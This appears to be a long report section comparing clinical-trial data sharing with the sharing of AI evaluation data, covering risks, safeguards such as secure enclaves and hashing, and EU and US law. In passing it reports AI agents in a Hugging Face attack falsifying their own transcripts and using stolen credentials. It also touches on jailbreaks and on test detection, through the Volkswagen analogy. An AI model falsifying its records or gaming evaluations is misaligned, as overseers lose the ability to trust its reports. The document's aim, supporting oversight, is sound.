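If a researcher doesn't intend to publish her results, Vivli can post them. If she doesn't hand them over within a year of finishing the analysis, or explain the delay, she can't get more data until she does.

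Her university owns any invention that comes from the work, such as a blood test that predicts who will respond to the drug. But the company gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention with its own data and drugs. It also has 180 days to decide whether to negotiate for an exclusive licence, and the negotiations can take another 180 days. A university hoping to start a business from the research might find these terms burdensome.

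Vivli and the company do not guarantee that the data are accurate or complete. This could matter a great deal. Facebook, for example, released a dataset that left out half its American users. The university must cover losses caused by its own breach of the agreement. The company can benefit from the agreement's protections without signing it.

The agreement runs for three years and then renews annually. Vivli can end it immediately if the university breaks the terms, and either side can end it on 60 days' notice without giving a reason. The university must then return or destroy the data, but its duties on publication and inventions continue.

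The Institute of Medicine's committee was unsure whether anyone would enforce such agreements, but thought they would still deter misuse and set professional standards. By 2018, Ross and colleagues had received no reports of anyone redistributing YODA's data. This is mildly reassuring, but a researcher who secretly passed on a file would be hard to catch.

### What reanalyses have found

#### The Anturane trial

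Regulators were commissioning independent reanalyses long before these services existed. The Anturane trial tested whether a drug prevented deaths after a heart attack, and its investigators reported encouraging results in 1980. The statistician David DeMets analysed the full data at the FDA's request. He recounts in the National Academies' *Reflections on Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2020) that the investigators' article had left out some deaths, because they had removed patients who they decided should never have joined the trial. With those deaths included, the results still favoured the drug but were no longer statistically significant.

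An invented example shows how omitting a few deaths can change a trial's apparent result. A trial with about 400 patients in each group reports 20 deaths on the drug and 35 on the placebo. If the drug had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the drug appears to work by the usual 5% standard. Adding back six omitted deaths on the drug and two on the placebo brings the totals to 26 and 37. The probability rises to about 15%, and the result no longer meets the standard.

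DeMets believes the case helped establish the rule that a trial's main analysis should include every patient assigned to a treatment. He needed individual records to see who was missing, because a table of the remaining patients would have looked normal.

#### Medtronic's bone-growth product

In 2011, surgeons writing in *The Spine Journal* accused company-funded researchers of understating the harms of Infuse, a Medtronic product used in surgery to join bones in the spine. Infuse contains rhBMP-2, a protein that stimulates bone growth. Medtronic approached the researchers who founded YODA about an independent study, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). Medtronic paid for the work, but YODA commissioned two teams to separately analyse patient-level data from published and unpublished trials.

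Both teams published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2013. A team at the University of York in England found that rhBMP-2 fused more bones than a graft of the patient's own bone did, but that it reduced pain by too little to matter to patients. It considered the evidence on cancer inconclusive. A team at Oregon Health & Science University found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft and concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms.

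The two teams' agreement that patients gained little is convincing because neither relied on the other's analysis. It also shows that a company can fund a credible review if someone else chooses the reviewers and they get all the data. Readers of METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic had no second analysis to compare with it.

Medtronic then made the data available to other researchers. It received only four requests, two of which led to papers, and ended the arrangement in 2015.

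#### Study 329

Study 329 compared the antidepressants paroxetine and imipramine with a placebo in 275 adolescents. The original 2001 article described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective. The trial was among those at issue in the paroxetine lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004.

Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in the *BMJ* in 2015 and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the outcomes the protocol had specified and found that neither drug worked better than the placebo. Both caused more harm than the placebo, including more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients on paroxetine and heart problems in those on imipramine.

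The team worked through a remote computer system. To check the harms, it needed the case report forms, the detailed records that trial doctors fill in for each patient. These came to about 77,000 pages, which the researchers could not print. They reported spending about 1,000 hours examining the forms of only a third of the patients, so they may have missed harms among the rest.

Other readers of the same forms might also disagree about what counts as suicidal behaviour, and the original investigators defended their conclusions. Some of the reanalysts had worked as experts for people suing drug companies. Those ties and the original study's funding are reasons to check the judgements of both groups. The result on effectiveness depends less on judgement, because the protocol fixed the main outcomes in advance.

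#### How often reanalysis changes the conclusion

Famous cases can't show how often reanalysis changes a trial's conclusions. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2014 that they had found 37 published reanalyses of trials. Thirteen (35%) led to a different conclusion from the original article about which patients to treat. In nine of these, the new conclusion was that doctors should treat more patients, in one that they should treat fewer, and in three that they should treat different ones.

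Researchers probably reanalyse trials they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results, so the study doesn't show that a third of trials are unreliable. Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from teams that shared no members with the original team, so the study is better evidence of how scarce independent checks were than of what they would find.

Florian Naudet and colleagues avoided some of this selection in a 2018 *BMJ* study. They requested data from 37 trials in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that required authors to share their data. They obtained usable data for 17 (46%) and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two of the other three contained errors that did not change the conclusions, and the third described its methods in too little detail for the team to repeat them.

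That is a good record for the 17, but authors who expected problems may have been less willing to share their data. Most of the trials remained unchecked even though their authors had published under a sharing policy, so a researcher couldn't assume that a promise of data would lead to access.

### How much researchers use the data

Researchers were slow to use these services at first. An early review of CSDR, YODA and a third programme found 3,255 available trials but only 234 proposals, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Demand has since grown. Vivli had received about 621 requests by November 2022 (Clinical Research News, *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research*, 2022) and 2,233 by 1 October 2026 (Vivli, 2026).

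| | YODA | Vivli | CSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 by August 2018 | 2,233 by October 2026 | 757 by April 2024 |
| Approved | 431 by January 2025 | 1,054 | 484 |
| Refused | None of the first 100 | 281 | 91, including those told to resubmit |
| Publications | 215 from 166 projects, as listed in January 2026 | 646 | 129 |

Researchers withdrew 865 of the Vivli requests, about three times as many as reviewers denied. These figures are only rough because Vivli's categories overlap, with counts that add up to more than the total. At YODA, some early applicants withdrew because the trials hadn't collected the data they needed or because their software wouldn't run on the secure platform.

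Many approved projects also produce nothing. By August 2018, researchers had abandoned 19 of the first 82 projects that received Johnson & Johnson data, usually because they were busy or lacked the statistical skills. In Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), YODA's co-director Joseph Ross says that many researchers had treated the data as an "extra" project. YODA now checks each year whether researchers are still working on their projects. The 166 projects with publications are equivalent to about 39% of the 431 approvals a year earlier, though some of the others will still be under way.

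Waiting times are harder to establish. CSDR reports an average of 5.5 months from submission to access for proposals submitted in 2021, but the figure covers only four of that year's 47 proposals. CSDR says negotiating the contract takes much less time if the researcher's institution accepts the standard version.

### Objections to sharing

#### Cost and low use

Preparing old data can take months. When one researcher asked YODA for data from all 123 trials it then listed, YODA estimated that the work would take more than six months, and the researcher settled for the data that were ready. Old data can also be hard to find or understand. DeMets had been lead statistician on a pacemaker trial, but when he returned to it a decade later, he first retrieved the wrong version of the data and then found that the documentation lacked important details.

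At the November 2019 National Academies workshop where DeMets described the Anturane trial, speakers asked whether sharing trial data was worth the effort. One example was SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure treatment. The *New England Journal of Medicine* ran a competition to find new uses for its data, and 143 groups reached the final round. Colin Baigent, another workshop participant, found that other researchers had cited the papers from the winning entries only 14 times.

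Citations are a poor measure of the value of checking trial data. Other researchers found errors in the SPRINT data after its release. None affected the outcome, but nobody could have known that before checking. A reanalysis that finds nothing wrong may get few citations and still give doctors good reason to trust a treatment.

Companies can reduce the cost by preparing data only when someone asks for it. Ross and colleagues report that researchers had requested 68% of the trials on YODA's list, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepare data in advance. DeMets would concentrate the money on large, late-stage trials, which most affect treatment. The Institute of Medicine argued that data users should share the cost, but fees could exclude researchers without grants.

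#### Careless reanalysis

Trialists also worry that outsiders will search the data for a striking result and frighten patients with it. Jeffrey Drazen of the *New England Journal of Medicine* warned at the workshop that "when you hunt for signals, you find them."

Publishing the plan in advance lets readers see which analyses a researcher added later. Ross and colleagues say that every paper submitted from YODA projects by 2018 described the analyses in its original proposal. But a plan can't guarantee that the researcher is competent. A contract template from CSDR (2017) refers to a statistician whom the review panel approves. YODA does not require a statistician, and the Institute of Medicine opposed such requirements. YODA's abandoned projects suggest that some applicants need statistical help, but a platform could offer that help without excluding everyone who lacks a qualified colleague.

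#### Loss of credit

Trials take years to run, and investigators often hope to write several papers from the data. If everyone gets the data at once, another team could publish the best findings first.

In *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials*, Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues examined 294 Johnson & Johnson trials available through YODA. They found 1,699 further papers that used the patient-level data. The trials' own investigators wrote 68.8% of these, and their papers received more citations a year than outsiders' papers did. Sharing has evidently not stopped the original investigators from publishing, although the study can't show how much they would have published without it.

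Several of the study's authors work for Johnson & Johnson or lead YODA, and they credit YODA with fostering this research. Their method doesn't establish that, because they counted any paper that used the trials' patient-level data, however its authors had obtained the data. Outsiders wrote 530 of the papers, but YODA had counted only 157 publications from its projects by January 2025, so most of the outsiders probably got the data another way.

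The Institute of Medicine tried to protect the investigators' interests with a timetable for trials that began after its 2015 report:

| Event | What the sponsor or investigators should share | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A plan for sharing the data | Before the first participant joins |
| End of the trial | Summary results, and a plain-language summary for participants | 12 months after the trial |
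| End of the trial | The full data package: data ready for analysis, protocol, analysis plan and computer code | 18 months after the trial, unless it supports an application to a regulator |
| Journal publication | The part of the package that supports the article | 6 months after publication |
| Regulatory approval | The full package and a redacted study report | 30 days after approval or 18 months after the trial, whichever is later |
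| Abandonment of the product | The full package and a redacted study report | 18 months after abandonment, unless another company takes the product over |

The 18 months give investigators time to write their papers. The six-month delay after publication was a compromise, since the committee would ideally have released the supporting data on the day the article appeared. During those six months, doctors may act on a result that no outsider can check. The committee therefore favoured faster release for trials likely to have a major effect on treatment or policy.

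The committee had no power to enforce its timetable. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much academic research, has more influence because it can attach conditions to grants. Since January 2023, it has expected researchers to share data from new projects by the time they publish or their funding ends, whichever comes first. This deadline is earlier than the committee's, but it does not apply to trials that companies fund themselves. YODA's leaders told the National Academy of Medicine that a legal mandate and a central portal like ClinicalTrials.gov could extend data sharing to those trials.

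## Risks of sharing evaluation data and the safeguards against them

Publishing the records of a drug trial cannot change how the drug works in the next patient. Publishing the records of an AI test can change how the next model scores, because developers train models on text from the internet. Sharing evaluation data also carries five other risks, which affect different layers of the data and last for different lengths of time:

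| Risk | Layers that carry it | Does it fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions enter training data | Test items, answer keys, grader code, transcripts | Not while anyone still uses the test |
| People misuse hazardous content | Biology and cyber test items, transcripts | Cyber partly; biology hardly at all |
| Rivals train on reasoning traces | Reasoning traces, transcripts | Yes, as better models appear |
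| Rivals learn trade secrets about training | Results from earlier versions, some test settings and outputs | Mostly, over a few years |
| Personal data and passwords leak | Transcripts, scores of human participants | Passwords yes; personal facts no |
| Someone steals data from the evaluator | Everything the evaluator stores | Only when the evaluator deletes the data |

Headline scores carry almost none of these risks. The same is true of a list showing which numbered questions a model passed, if the questions stay private. Such a list would be enough for researchers to calculate a paired margin of error.

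Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of different kinds of access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They placed evaluation data in the lowest-risk group overall, along with ordinary questioning of a model, but rated its risk of accidental exposure as high. They gave a medium rating to stolen login details, to clues that help a rival reproduce the model's abilities, and to jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. The ratings measure how much a kind of access would contribute to a harm, not how likely the harm is, and the researchers accept that some of the threats are hypothetical.

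### The evidence for each risk

#### Test questions in training data

Publishing transcripts can spoil a test as thoroughly as publishing the answer key, because a transcript contains the question and often a correct solution. A developer's software can collect the transcripts from the web as training data, and the next model then learns the answers. Transcripts can also spoil tests of behaviour, because a model trained on transcripts of one sandbox test may recognise the next.

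There is strong evidence that benchmark data leaks into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. Its later audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of the same problem.

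This risk lasts as long as the test is in use, because copies stay online and each new model may learn from them. Once evaluators retire a test, publishing its transcripts can do little further damage to it.

#### Hazardous biological and cyber content

Developers often run their tests for dangerous abilities on helpful-only versions of their models, so a transcript may contain answers that the released model would refuse to give. The test questions may be hazardous too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that a leaked test on a subject such as cybersecurity could itself threaten national security.

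Hurel and colleagues describe no case in which someone used a leaked evaluation transcript to cause harm, and they rate the risk of someone weaponising evaluation data as low. But developers have published hardly any hazardous transcripts, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

An attack on a software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, although many install fixes late. A method for making a virus more dangerous could remain useful for decades. Jailbreaks fall in between, because a developer can block one on its current model but a variant may work on the next.

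#### Rivals that train on reasoning traces

A company can improve its model by training it on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they include the steps as well as the answer. Hurel and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large numbers of automated queries, though that allegation was about ordinary paid access rather than evaluation data.

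Open research is better evidence that training on another model's outputs works. In early 2025, the s1 project, led by Stanford researchers, greatly improved an open model's performance in mathematics by training it on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. METR received about 1,300 transcripts when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so a release of that size could in principle help a competitor. It would probably help less than the s1 data did, because the s1 researchers carefully chose questions that would teach a model well.

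Rivals can already buy a model's answers, so most of the added risk comes from the raw traces that developers withhold from customers. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when an evaluator obtains traces by questioning a model. They do not rate the risk of model theft through stored evaluation data. A model's traces soon lose their value to its developer's closest rivals, but a company two years behind could still learn from them.

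#### Trade secrets about training

Most evaluation data reveal little about how a developer built its model. Scores from successive snapshots of a model are an exception, because a rival could infer from a sudden jump when a new method took effect and how much it helped. The probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word are another exception. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators could use these probabilities to get precise results from fewer runs, but that researchers have also used such outputs to work out part of a model's hidden structure.

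Theft of AI secrets does happen. According to Hurel and colleagues, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers. But he was an insider with direct access, so his case is only loose evidence about the risk from outside evaluators.

Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a two-year-old method needs about eight times as much computing power as a current one. The secrecy requirement in OpenAI's sample contract ends after two years, except for trade secrets. If the estimate is right, many of those trade secrets will have lost much of their value after two years, though a few good ideas stay in use for a decade.

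#### Personal data and passwords

A transcript can contain personal data if the test uses real customer conversations or if an agent has access to email or the web. The scores of people who took a test for comparison with a model can also identify them. Dyno's RNA test had only 57 participants, so a colleague might recognise one from a job title and an unusually high score.

Leaked passwords are a more immediate danger. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials, which could well appear in their transcripts. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft in 2025 in which attackers used login tokens from an AI chatbot to copy large volumes of customer records from Salesforce, mainly to find more passwords and access keys. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but personal data such as a patient's diagnosis can't be replaced, and there seems to be no public measurement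 of how much personal data evaluation logs contain.

#### Theft from the evaluator

An evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them but have a much smaller security team than any of them. In the closest precedent that Hurel and colleagues describe, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. They also mention a contractor that left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use in training Anthropic's AI, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it. Both cases show how information can leak after a developer shares it, although neither involved theft of evaluation data from an evaluator.

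### What the safeguards cost researchers

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. Each risk affects particular layers, so the safeguards can differ by layer.

#### Removing part of a record

A redactor replaces each sensitive passage with a label giving the reason, such as "hazardous method" or "personal data". The label helps a researcher judge what is missing, and some evaluators' agreements also allow her to say publicly whether the missing material affects her conclusions.

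Researchers can't search text that has been removed. If a model wrote, halfway through describing a dangerous procedure, that it suspected it was being tested, removing the whole passage would also remove the evidence a researcher needed. A more careful editor would cut only the quantities and ingredients. For personal data, the editor can replace each person's name with a different invented one and use it throughout, so that researchers can still follow who did what. Editing this way takes much longer than deleting whole pages.

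#### Waiting before release

Delaying publication works best for risks that fade. A developer could publish a transcript of a cyber evaluation once most users have fixed the flaw it reveals, or release reasoning traces once much better models are on sale. Delay does not reduce the risk from a biological method, which would be as dangerous in two years as it is now.

If access to the data is delayed, outsiders' results arrive too late to influence a release. After two years, outsiders might be reading the records of a model that its developer had already retired.

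#### Holding back some of the questions

A tester can also publish a random sample of questions, with their transcripts, and keep the rest private. Suppose a tester publishes 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, and a later model gets 85% of the published questions right and 75% of the private ones. The standard error of the gap is about 3 points, so this 10-point gap would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the published set, while a 3-point gap could easily be chance.

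This protection limits how many transcripts the researcher sees, so she could miss a serious fault. If the fault affects ten of the 1,000 questions, there is about an 11% chance that her sample includes none of them.

#### Encryption and marker strings

Testers can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of test data. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. An evaluator can also check whether a finished model can complete the string, which would suggest that the model was trained on the files.

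Researchers can easily add marker strings to evaluation data, but the strings only work if developers filter out text containing them and people who copy a question also copy the string. BIG-bench included such a string, but parts of the benchmark still entered GPT-4's training data.

Encrypting public logs is a little stronger as a safeguard, because automated collectors then get only unreadable text. Kapoor and colleagues encrypted the agent logs they released and provided a tool for decrypting them. This prevents accidental collection, but it can't stop a rival that wants the data, since anyone can use the tool.

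#### Managed access and on-site devices

More sensitive records need contracts like those that cover patient-level trial data. Hurel and colleagues would also limit access to what the evaluation needs, make login details expire automatically and require breaches to be reported. The evaluator would have to pass a security check before receiving anything. A university department without security staff might fail this check however good its research.

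Under a stricter arrangement, researchers read records only on the developer's devices or premises, as METR did at OpenAI in August. This makes copying difficult, but researchers can't return to a transcript after they leave, and they may be unable to use their own software. The developer may also be able to see what they search for.

#### Letting only checked results leave

In a secure computing environment, the researcher sends her analysis to the data and receives only the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how this worked at Dailymotion, a French video site. Outside researchers wanted to know whether its algorithms favoured sexually suggestive videos:

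1. Dailymotion put its real data on a secure server and gave the researchers invented data in the same format.
2. The researchers wrote their code on the invented data and explained what it would do.
3. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
4. The researchers received the results, which showed that the algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

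The software came from OpenMined, a nonprofit. OpenMined has also worked with EleutherAI, a research group, on a similar demonstration in which outsiders could query a private set of AI training data without reading it.

Even averages can reveal individual records. Suppose the 57 participants in a test have an average score of 0.40, and the average without one of them is 0.39. That person's score must be 57 × 0.40 − 56 × 0.39 = 0.96. Someone therefore has to check the results for such combinations before releasing them. The operator can instead add a small random error to every answer, a technique called differential privacy, but this makes the researcher's estimates less precise.

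This approach works for questions that a researcher can specify in advance. It works much less well for transcripts, because researchers often find problems only by reading them. METR might never have written a query for falsified transcripts at OpenAI, because it did not know that agents had falsified any. In the projects that Beers and Toner describe, the company could also reject any question.

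### How METR protects developers' data

METR has published the precautions it was using on 17 February 2026, before it placed staff inside Anthropic. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can query the model or see its transcripts. They refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also use a private copy of METR's software for each evaluation.

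METR also requires phishing-resistant logins, restricts most services to approved devices and monitors its systems for unusual activity. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a model.

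These rules are stricter than many academics would expect, and they have drawbacks. A mistake in interpreting a transcript is harder to catch when few colleagues can see the transcript. Staff also must not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, so they may be unable to correct a misleading claim that they know is wrong.

METR has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, meaning an auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. A Type II audit would test whether they worked over several months. METR doesn't say in its description how long it keeps transcripts, although Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a policy on this. When they wrote in May, there was no shared international standard for outsiders' access, and companies decided case by case.

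### Hiding the test from the developer

Most of these safeguards protect the developer. The evaluator may have secrets too, such as questions that no model has seen. Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict between these needs the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets:

- P<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner.
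- P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

Sharing evaluation data creates a privacy problem when the developer or the evaluator needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when both need such information. For example, an evaluator may need details of a model's training that the developer considers a trade secret. The developer may want proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, but watching the test would reveal the evaluator's private questions.

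Evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Some developers offer not to keep any data, but an evaluator has no obvious way to check. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without knowing the test procedure.

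However, keeping a test's method secret from the developer can make the test worse. Anthropic said it could have helped the team that became METR find more worrying behaviour in one of its models if it had known more about the team's method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead tell evaluators more about their models. That would preserve evaluators' independence, but they might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

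A neutral organisation that had access to both the model and the questions could solve the problem without new technology. Developers would have to give up some control to it, and it would be an attractive target for thieves.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's digital signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it.

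The chip also calculates a hash of the software in the enclave and signs it, a process called attestation. The developer and the evaluator each check that the signature is genuine and recent and that the hash matches the software they agreed on. They then send the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

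#### The trial with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tested a secure enclave in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, on Microsoft's cloud.

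Both organisations uploaded invented versions of their material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real thing. Both then approved the code and checked the enclave. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call, and only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went on moving the files and running the test. (Beers and Toner say that running the evaluation took "under two hours", but OpenMined's more exact figure comes from the people who did it.)

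The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but not that either would trust the enclave with a real secret. The trial also left some information exposed, because the institute could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could read the test code.

#### The first proprietary model

In August 2026, Google announced double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could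 not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff could read the model's complete answers, not just a score.

Trask and Messing's team also had a plan for code that one side wants to hide. The owner blacks out the secret parts, and software checks that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The plan did not fully work for Gemini because replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with open ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

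An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this test, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The test was a real improvement on trusting Google's promise not to record the prompts, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

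#### Obstacles at frontier scale

The largest models don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In June 2025, *Attestable Audits* pointed out that enclaves could not yet combine several such chips, and the Gemini tests still used only one chip. Trask and colleagues describe larger groups of chips as the next step.

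Using more chips also creates more ways for information to leak. Someone who can't read the messages between chips may still learn about a model's design from their timing. Speed is a smaller problem, since enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that lawyers and code reviewers were the main bottleneck.

Agents will be even harder to test in an enclave. An enclave protects secrets partly by blocking outgoing connections, but an agent may need the web to do its task. Evaluators could copy the websites it needs into the enclave, but the test would be less realistic.

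### Proving that a record has not changed

Enclaves use hashes to identify software, and a developer could also use them to protect evaluation records. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of a transcript produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

A developer could publish a hash of each transcript as soon as the run ended and keep the transcript private. An outsider who received the transcript two years later could use the hash to check that nobody had edited it after the hash was published.

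The developer can publish one code instead of thousands by combining the codes in pairs, hashing each pair and repeating until one remains, an arrangement called a Merkle tree. With 10,000 transcripts, the developer could later prove that any one of them belonged to the original set by supplying about 14 other codes.

Redaction makes it harder to verify a file by its hash, because a redacted file no longer matches the original hash. The developer can instead hash each message separately, so that outsiders can check the messages that remain. It should also add random characters to each message before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short redacted message such as "pass" or "fail", hash the guess and see whether it matched.

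A hash cannot show that a record was accurate when it was hashed. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts as they worked, and hashing those transcripts afterwards would not have revealed this. Hashing could have helped with the agents' message board, which agents could have altered before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had stored a hash of each message as it arrived, somewhere the agents couldn't reach, investigators could have checked whether any messages had been changed.

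A hash cannot prove that a set of records is complete. A developer could run a test 20 times and publish hashes for only the best eight runs. If each run were given a public number before it started, outsiders could see which ones were missing, but they still could not detect practice runs that were never registered.

Outsiders also need to know which model produced the records. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design, and a hash of the model's weights could serve as one. If the hash from an evaluation matched the hash of the released model, it would show that the two files were identical, but not that the company's servers used that file to answer customers' questions.

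## What the law requires developers to record and disclose

Few laws require developers to keep test records, and a hash can show that a record is unaltered only if the developer kept it. No American or European law on frontier AI gives an academic without a contract a right to raw evaluation data, and the main bill in the US Congress would not create one. The existing laws mostly require developers to publish summaries, though a regulator or a hired auditor may see more. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not cover developers' tests of their models.

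The New York and Illinois laws below take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Instrument | Test records to keep | What the developer publishes | What it may withhold | Who else can see the data | What outside researchers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation methods and results; representatives of non-EU developers keep them for 10 years | No test results | Does not arise | The European Commission and experts it appoints | No right to data |
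| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions and results of evaluations, for 10 years | Summaries of its framework and risk reports, where needed to deal with systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | The EU AI Office; evaluators the developer selects | A chance to apply to test released models |
| California SB 53 | No general duty; redacted passages for five years | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | A state emergency office, which gets summaries and incident reports | No right to data |
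| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's rule | Close to California's rule | Close to California's rule | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No right to data |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit results | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Close to California's rule | An independent auditor; state officials get the redacted report | No right to data |
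| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audit reports while a model is deployed, plus five years; assessments and supporting materials for five years | Framework; results of risk assessments; redacted audits and assessments | As in California, plus risk-prevention mechanisms and personal data | Auditors, licensed verifiers and federal officials | No right to data |

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models must test them, document the tests and keep the documentation up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results. The annex does not mention transcripts and does not clearly require developers to keep them.

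Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any further information needed to check a developer's compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

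The Commission can obtain only the records that developers choose to keep. For example, to check Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, the Commission could ask for the transcripts of the three protein-design runs behind that judgement. If Anthropic had deleted them, the Commission could order a new evaluation, but that would not replace the original records.

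An academic could see the transcripts if the Commission appointed her as an expert. Article 78 would then require her, like everyone who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Officials must also request only what is strictly necessary. The article protects information the Commission receives, so the Commission could presumably publish a conclusion based on that information, but it is unclear how much of the evidence it could include.

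### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is one of the few rules anywhere that require a developer to hand over raw test records without a specific request.

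Five samples are enough to show a reader what a test looks like, but they often won't include an example of a fault. In METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, about 7% of the transcripts contained clear evidence of falsification. Five random transcripts would have had about a 70% chance of including none of those. The AI Office would have needed around 40 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

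The Code also requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model before release. Developers can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Evaluators should get adequate time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they should also get reasoning traces, versions of the model with few safeguards, test sets and the results of past evaluations.

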